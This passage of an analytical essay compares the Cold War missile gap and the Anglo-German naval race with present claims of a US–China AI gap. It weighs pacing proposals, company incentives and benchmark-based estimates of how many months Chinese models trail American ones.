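The number four does not appear in the published text of the September estimate. The joint judgement there is 10 to 25 launchers, and the June estimate was higher still, at 50 to 100. Ellsberg may have remembered something in the passages that are still secret, or the number of launchers that analysts had actually identified. At the low end, the agencies did allow for a "token" salvo from a few launchers at the test range and one complex, "perhaps Plesetsk". Four may well be close to the actual size of the Soviet force, but the agencies did not give the President that figure.

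The difference changes the size of the error but not its direction. The United States had 40 missiles, so 10 to 25 Soviet launchers would mean an American lead of between about three to two and four to one. The Air Force's figure of 50 would still have left the Soviet Union slightly ahead. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, let Moscow know in a speech that Washington no longer believed in the gap.

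American missile plans did not shrink to match. Gresham writes that General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number the United States eventually built. The inflated estimates helped his case because the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to base the size of the American force on the size of the Soviet one.

### The "AI gap"

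*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, repeats Ellsberg's count of four missiles against forty in an argument partly about AI. The article introduces the "mistaken sprint", in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly believes that a rival is doing the same. Its examples are the missile gap and the American atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who worked on the bomb feared a German one, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In both cases, according to the article, the main result was that a very dangerous weapon arrived sooner.

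That conclusion is too strong for the missile gap. The United States was already test-firing an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success, so the scare may have sped up and enlarged the American force but did not start it. The article also describes the Army and Navy dissents as "sidelined", but the August 1960 estimate included them alongside the other agencies' choices, though the public could not read them.

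The article weakens its own warning by conceding that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the atomic bomb project, given how little they knew in 1942. If so, a sprint can be a reasonable decision at the time and still turn out to have been unnecessary. The two cases support spending more on finding out what the rival is doing, as the article recommends.

It then turns to what it calls the "frothier warnings" in Washington about an "AI gap" with China. It answers that in 2022 the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, the most influential research and the pool of talent. The AI researcher Missy Cummings has made a more lasting argument, that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that rivals may then spend heavily to match abilities that do not exist. Khrushchev bluffed this way about missiles until satellites could photograph the launch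 sites. Software has no launch sites to photograph, although it is harder to bluff about a model that the public can use.

A year later the comparison appeared in *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), a commentary by Christopher Mouton, an engineer at Ellsberg's old employer, RAND. The title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. Mouton lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among half a dozen modern worries about China, along with gaps in hypersonic missiles, microchips and cobalt. He complains that people treat every shortfall as a threat to the nation's existence when only some matter for security, but he does not call any of the gaps imaginary. The commentary offers no test for telling which gaps matter and contains no figures on Chinese AI, so it cannot show that the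 AI gap is harmless.

The trade-press article *Do we have an AI gap* compares the phrase "AI gap" to the missile gap, as a "rallying cry" that justifies ever larger AI budgets, but it also concedes that China may be ahead in military and surveillance uses. The phrase can be partly true even if it helps someone win a budget, just as the reports of early German contracts were true in the naval scare.

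### Pacing and the size of the lead

By the autumn of 2026 the comparison had become part of a dispute over pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, so that safety work can keep up. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in an essay, but with a limit. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that, under this limit, democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

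Under such a rule, the estimate of the rival's progress largely determines the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are nine months ahead. They could then slow down by up to nine months without falling behind. If officials believe the lead is only three months, they will permit a delay of only three, and six months of safety work will be lost because they overestimated China. If the lead is really three months and officials believe it is nine, they may permit a delay of nine and put China six months ahead. The Admiralty also risked errors in both directions, but it could correct an underestimate by ordering more ships the next year.

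*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) makes the most direct use of the precedent. Ben Vagle, a law student at Stanford, published the article on the legal site Just Security on 6 October. It argues that people who say pacing would let China "win the AI race" misread Beijing's capabilities. The missile gap gives a reason to check estimates of those capabilities, but it cannot prove Vagle's claim, which depends on what the check finds.

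Others have used the missile gap to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column of 17 September, Thiessen (2026) argues that the United States could always have closed a missile gap by building faster, while an AI gap might be permanent. Thiessen cites Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that better AI helps to build better AI, so whoever falls behind may never catch up. Brose concludes that the United States must be careful but "cannot slow down". Anduril sells autonomous weapons, so Brose has an interest much like Mulliner's in naval guns, though Mulliner was right about Krupp's expansion.

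The column makes the missile gap sound safer than it looked at the time. In August 1960 the agencies thought that, if the Air Force's forecast was right, the Soviet Union would be highly confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in one salvo. People who believed that did not think they had time to catch up. They feared even a temporary gap because the enemy might use it, so the idea of a lead that can never be overcome is older than AI. The new and serious part of the AI argument is the mechanism, in which a lead helps a country extend it. But if AI works that way, the country in front is already pulling away. Brose's reasoning then makes falling behind more harmful without making it more likely, and how likely it is depends on how far ahead the United States is now.

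Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that nobody has said what being ahead means. One country might have the model that scores best on a mathematics test while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles. In 1909 and 1960, both sides of the argument agreed on what to count.

China might also refuse to join a pacing agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept one that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. The German example is slightly more encouraging, since Tirpitz was willing to accept second place and the talks stalled over neutrality.

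### The naval race as a reason to stay ahead

These explicit warnings about overrating Chinese AI all use the missile gap as their precedent. Writers cite the Anglo-German naval race less often, and they have used it to argue for building more.

*AI Race*, an essay by Prasad and Welch for the newsletter ChinaTalk, responds to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Prasad and Welch distinguish a definite race, which has a finish line and a prize the winner keeps, from an indefinite race, which has no finish and in which a competitor can reverse any loss and only the position at each moment matters. Their historical example of an indefinite race is the naval race before 1914. They call AI an indefinite race too, and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China at all times, because even a short period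 of Chinese parity might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan before the chance passed.

Prasad and Welch are wrong to write that by 1908 Germany had four dreadnoughts and Britain two. Germany completed its first in October 1909, almost three years after HMS *Dreadnought* entered service. The German programme for 1908–09 had four large ships and the British programme had two, so Prasad and Welch seem to have mistaken one year's orders for the size of the fleets. The mistake turns a British lead into a German one. They also quote the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait!" and Churchill's joke about the compromise, but don't mention that the forecast behind both proved wrong.

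The error does not destroy Prasad and Welch's argument, which depends more on the idea of an indefinite race than on the ship counts. But that idea is hard to reconcile with Thiessen's column. If a country can reverse any loss in AI, it will have time to respond to a real alarm, so a false one is a poor reason to rush. If some losses are permanent, the naval race is the wrong model. Prasad and Welch are inconsistent on this point, since they also warn that a Chinese lead in AI could make the gap between the two economies grow exponentially.

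They also assume that an American lead will deter China. Bauschard cites a report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on the danger that a lead could instead provoke China. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were about to build AI as capable as people in most fields, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Both arguments involve Chinese leaders who think their time to act is running out, but they differ on whether American strength would restrain those leaders.

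Bellin, who wants Washington to respond to China's navy as Britain responded to McKenna's warning, repeats McKenna's forecast that Germany would have 21 large ships in the spring of 1912 and does not mention that Germany had only nine by then. Bellin's case for more American ships is better than McKenna's in one respect, because it starts from a count of ships in service, 340 Chinese against 294 American in 2023, while McKenna had to guess at unfinished ships. The figure of 440 Chinese ships by 2030, however, is again a forecast. Bellin also concedes that the raw count hides an American advantage in technology and in aircraft carriers, of which the United States had eleven and China two.

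## Claims about Chinese AI set against the evidence

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as people in most fields.) The *New Yorker* reported this, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it without mentioning any evidence that Altman gave. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

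China did publish a national plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But a Manhattan Project would also need computing power, and according to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise it. This is only moderate evidence against a secret programme, which might hide its machines. More evidence comes from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company whose R1 model came close to American ones at lower cost in January 2025. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about the company's innovations beforehand. A state eight years into a secret AGI project would probably have watched its best engineers more closely. Mulliner wanted government orders too, but he wrote about workshops at Essen that an attaché could visit.

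### Three times the money

Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale AI prepares data for training AI models and won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Its defense market was growing quickly, as the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

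Transformer reports the ratio but not what Wang counted. He may have meant government money, military money, or a share of some budget. If he meant all spending, the ratio is far from current figures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), gives $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States and $581.7 billion of AI investment worldwide. Three times the American figure would be $858 billion, more than the worldwide total. That total may leave out Chinese state funds, but they would have to come to at least $560 billion for Wang's ratio to hold today. The figures are more recent than his claim, so they don't show whether it was true when he made it.

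Spending on compute is similarly unbalanced. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, so the gap with Alibaba or ByteDance would presumably be smaller.

Wang was far from the only one with something to sell. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. Because people cite the same rival to justify opposite policies, a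 speaker's interest is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Critics of the race story have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, has close links with Anthropic.

### How many months behind

Most arguments now depend on the model gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, wrote in the spring of 2026 that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to "roughly two to three months". He gives no method for the estimate. He uses it to argue that American chip controls have failed, so a small gap helps his case, as it helps a company asking for subsidies.

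Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

The most informative test comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The two figures differ mainly because they are based on different benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing the scores and included two benchmarks that are not public.

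CAISI uses a scoring method borrowed from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model closest to DeepSeek V4's level, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

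The gap between the two models varies widely by subject, which the average does not show. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 100 per cent. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent.

A percentage gap can look tiny when both models score near the top of an easy test, because only a few points can separate them. Stanford's report puts the gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising.

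People who agree on the models' scores can still disagree about how many months separate the two countries. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly. In an invented example, American models score 95 in January and 105 in April, and a Chinese model scores 100 in July. The gap is six months if measured from the weaker American model and three if measured from the stronger one. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results, which would give a figure between the two.

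Some low estimates of China's lag in AI come from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found a four-month lag between the two in 2026. Most leading open models are Chinese, but the comparison is by release method rather than by country.

### The alarm over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the next day, opened with the claim that the "commanding lead" was gone. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap within "weeks".

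Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less. These results are impressive, but beating the newest models at one skill and an older flagship in the broader ranking does not erase their makers' lead.

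A week later UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to 28.5. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers called these results preliminary. They assessed only hacking and did not estimate the gap in months. They had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers could not use.

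The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios had warned of this in the body of its article. It had also argued there, more soundly than in its headline, that China could close a gap quickly even if American labs reopened it.

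The American labs maintained that they were still ahead. In a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast shortly after the release, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI guessed about six. Neither described a calculation. A very small lead would worry their investors, and a very large one would weaken Anthropic's argument for tighter chip controls, so both companies had reasons to give a figure in between. But their figures agree with CAISI's, which came from published tests.

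| Who made the estimate | When | Basis | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | None given | 2–3 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Index of many tests | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | About 2 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks fixed in advance | About 8 |
| OpenAI's Baker | Summer 2026 | Own judgement | About 6 |
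| Anthropic's Chhabra | Summer 2026 | Own judgement | 6–9 |

The newest figure, from late November, is at the high end of the estimates. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect. This is a forecast, and the last dramatic forecast, in July, turned out poorly. The best-supported range for 2026 is roughly six to nine months for general ability. Under Amodei's pacing rule, an official who believed Graylin's figure instead of this range would allow a pause about a third as long.

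### What China says it wants

The race story also assumes that Beijing is trying to build AGI first. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its goal is to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous.

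These documents are good evidence of the government's peacetime priorities, but they are less useful for forecasting than Tirpitz's Fleet Law, from which the Admiralty could learn how many ships to expect. An AI strategy that leaves out AGI doesn't show how capable the next Chinese model will be, because the companies that build the models have their own aims and can build something the government never asked for. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, though they have far less money for it than their American rivals, and some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Graylin, who stresses how independent these companies are, accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest.

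Official attention to AI is growing, too. Chhabra noted that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had devoted a session to AI, and that Xi Jinping treats it as a strategic technology. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software, ABC News reported. Fear of American models is different from a plan to overtake them, but it could lead to one. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, warn that each country's investment looks like aggression to the other, so a race can begin because both sides believe in it. China could then start the kind of Manhattan Project that Altman described years earlier.

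### When China did better than expected

Forecasters have also underestimated Chinese AI. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek matched the approach with R1 four months later. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before R1 wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

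The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, found that leading open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025. In 2026, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowed the gap to between four and seven months, though it was somewhat longer on extended attacks. An estimate that assumed a fixed gap would therefore have underrated the Chinese models.

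In a more recent warning, from December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said China was building AI into the networks that find targets and guide missiles "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds has access to secret intelligence, so his warning is worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot check it. It has little to do with the model gap, since a targeting network depends on satellites, sensors and communications and may not need a frontier model. The head of Booz Allen, a defence contractor that specialises in AI, sat on the same panel and agreed that the technology was important.

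The best argument that the United States could lose is that China could win through wide adoption of its models, even without having the better one. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes how this might happen. Chinese labs give their models away or charge little for them. Developers around the world adopt and adapt them, and the adaptations lead to better models and more users. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had over 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. CNAS's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025) also predicts that cheap exports will spread Chinese influence abroad. Gul adds that China has dozens of capable labs, so holding back one of them would achieve little.

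Graylin extends the argument to the armed forces, for whom a laboratory lead of six or nine months is worth little if a model takes longer than that to install. Certifying a model for secret work in the United States can take more than a year, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old.

This is a serious case, and its military half does not depend on the size of the model gap. The commercial half has a weakness, which Graylin himself points out. Chinese labs cannot see in detail how people use models that users run on their own machines, so the labs learn less from a download than from a paying customer. Chhabra also said that the makers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already struggling to meet demand because they lacked compute.

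### Ships and models

A finished AI model is in some ways easier to judge than a battleship. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 on rented American chips, whereas no British officer could take *Oldenburg* to sea. But an unfinished model is much harder to judge than an unfinished ship, because outsiders can't see it being built, as a visitor standing on the harbour ice could see a ship's keel. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap in early 2026 at under two months by release dates, but at about six months if it counts Anthropic's stronger Mythos model, which Anthropic already had in February but had not released.

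Models are also easier to copy. In distillation, a lab trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic says three Chinese labs did this to its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be about 18 months without distillation, though he gave no calculation and his company wants the government to act. Baker was more cautious, saying China's researchers would have very capable models anyway.

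Extrapolating a lab's progress is risky when the lab is copying the leader. A lab that learns from the leader's models can close most of the gap quickly and then stall, because, as Chhabra said, distillation does not take a lab right up to the frontier. A forecaster who extended the trend from Kimi K3 would have predicted a Chinese lead by the autumn. Such errors at least come to light sooner than they did in 1909, since the Admiralty's forecast took three years to fail and the July headline took about two months.

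Chips are the nearest equivalent to German armour plate, the bottleneck that the Admiralty overlooked. An analyst today could make the same mistake by counting China's researchers and new power stations but not its chips. Chhabra estimates that China is adding seven to eight times as much energy as America. However, he also said, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen," and pointed out that the heads of Chinese labs themselves complain about a lack of compute.

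China's chip shortage differs from Germany's armour problem. A battleship could not go to sea without its armour, but a lab short of chips can look for more efficient methods. The British figures show Chinese models gaining ground despite the shortage. Germany's problem lay with its own suppliers, whereas Washington imposed much of China's shortage and could lift it. Beijing has added to the shortage by requiring Chinese companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Chinese chips remain one or two generations behind the best, according to Graylin, but some labs already train models on them.

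Smuggling makes the shortage hard to measure. Colin Kahl, who hosted the podcast with Chhabra and Baker, spoke of advanced Nvidia chips in illicit data centres and of Chinese labs renting compute in countries such as Malaysia. Axios described extensive smuggling networks, but neither source gave a number. Uncounted chips make estimates of Chinese compute too low, which is the opposite of the Admiralty's error. Tests of released models avoid this problem because a model's score reflects whatever chips its makers managed to get.
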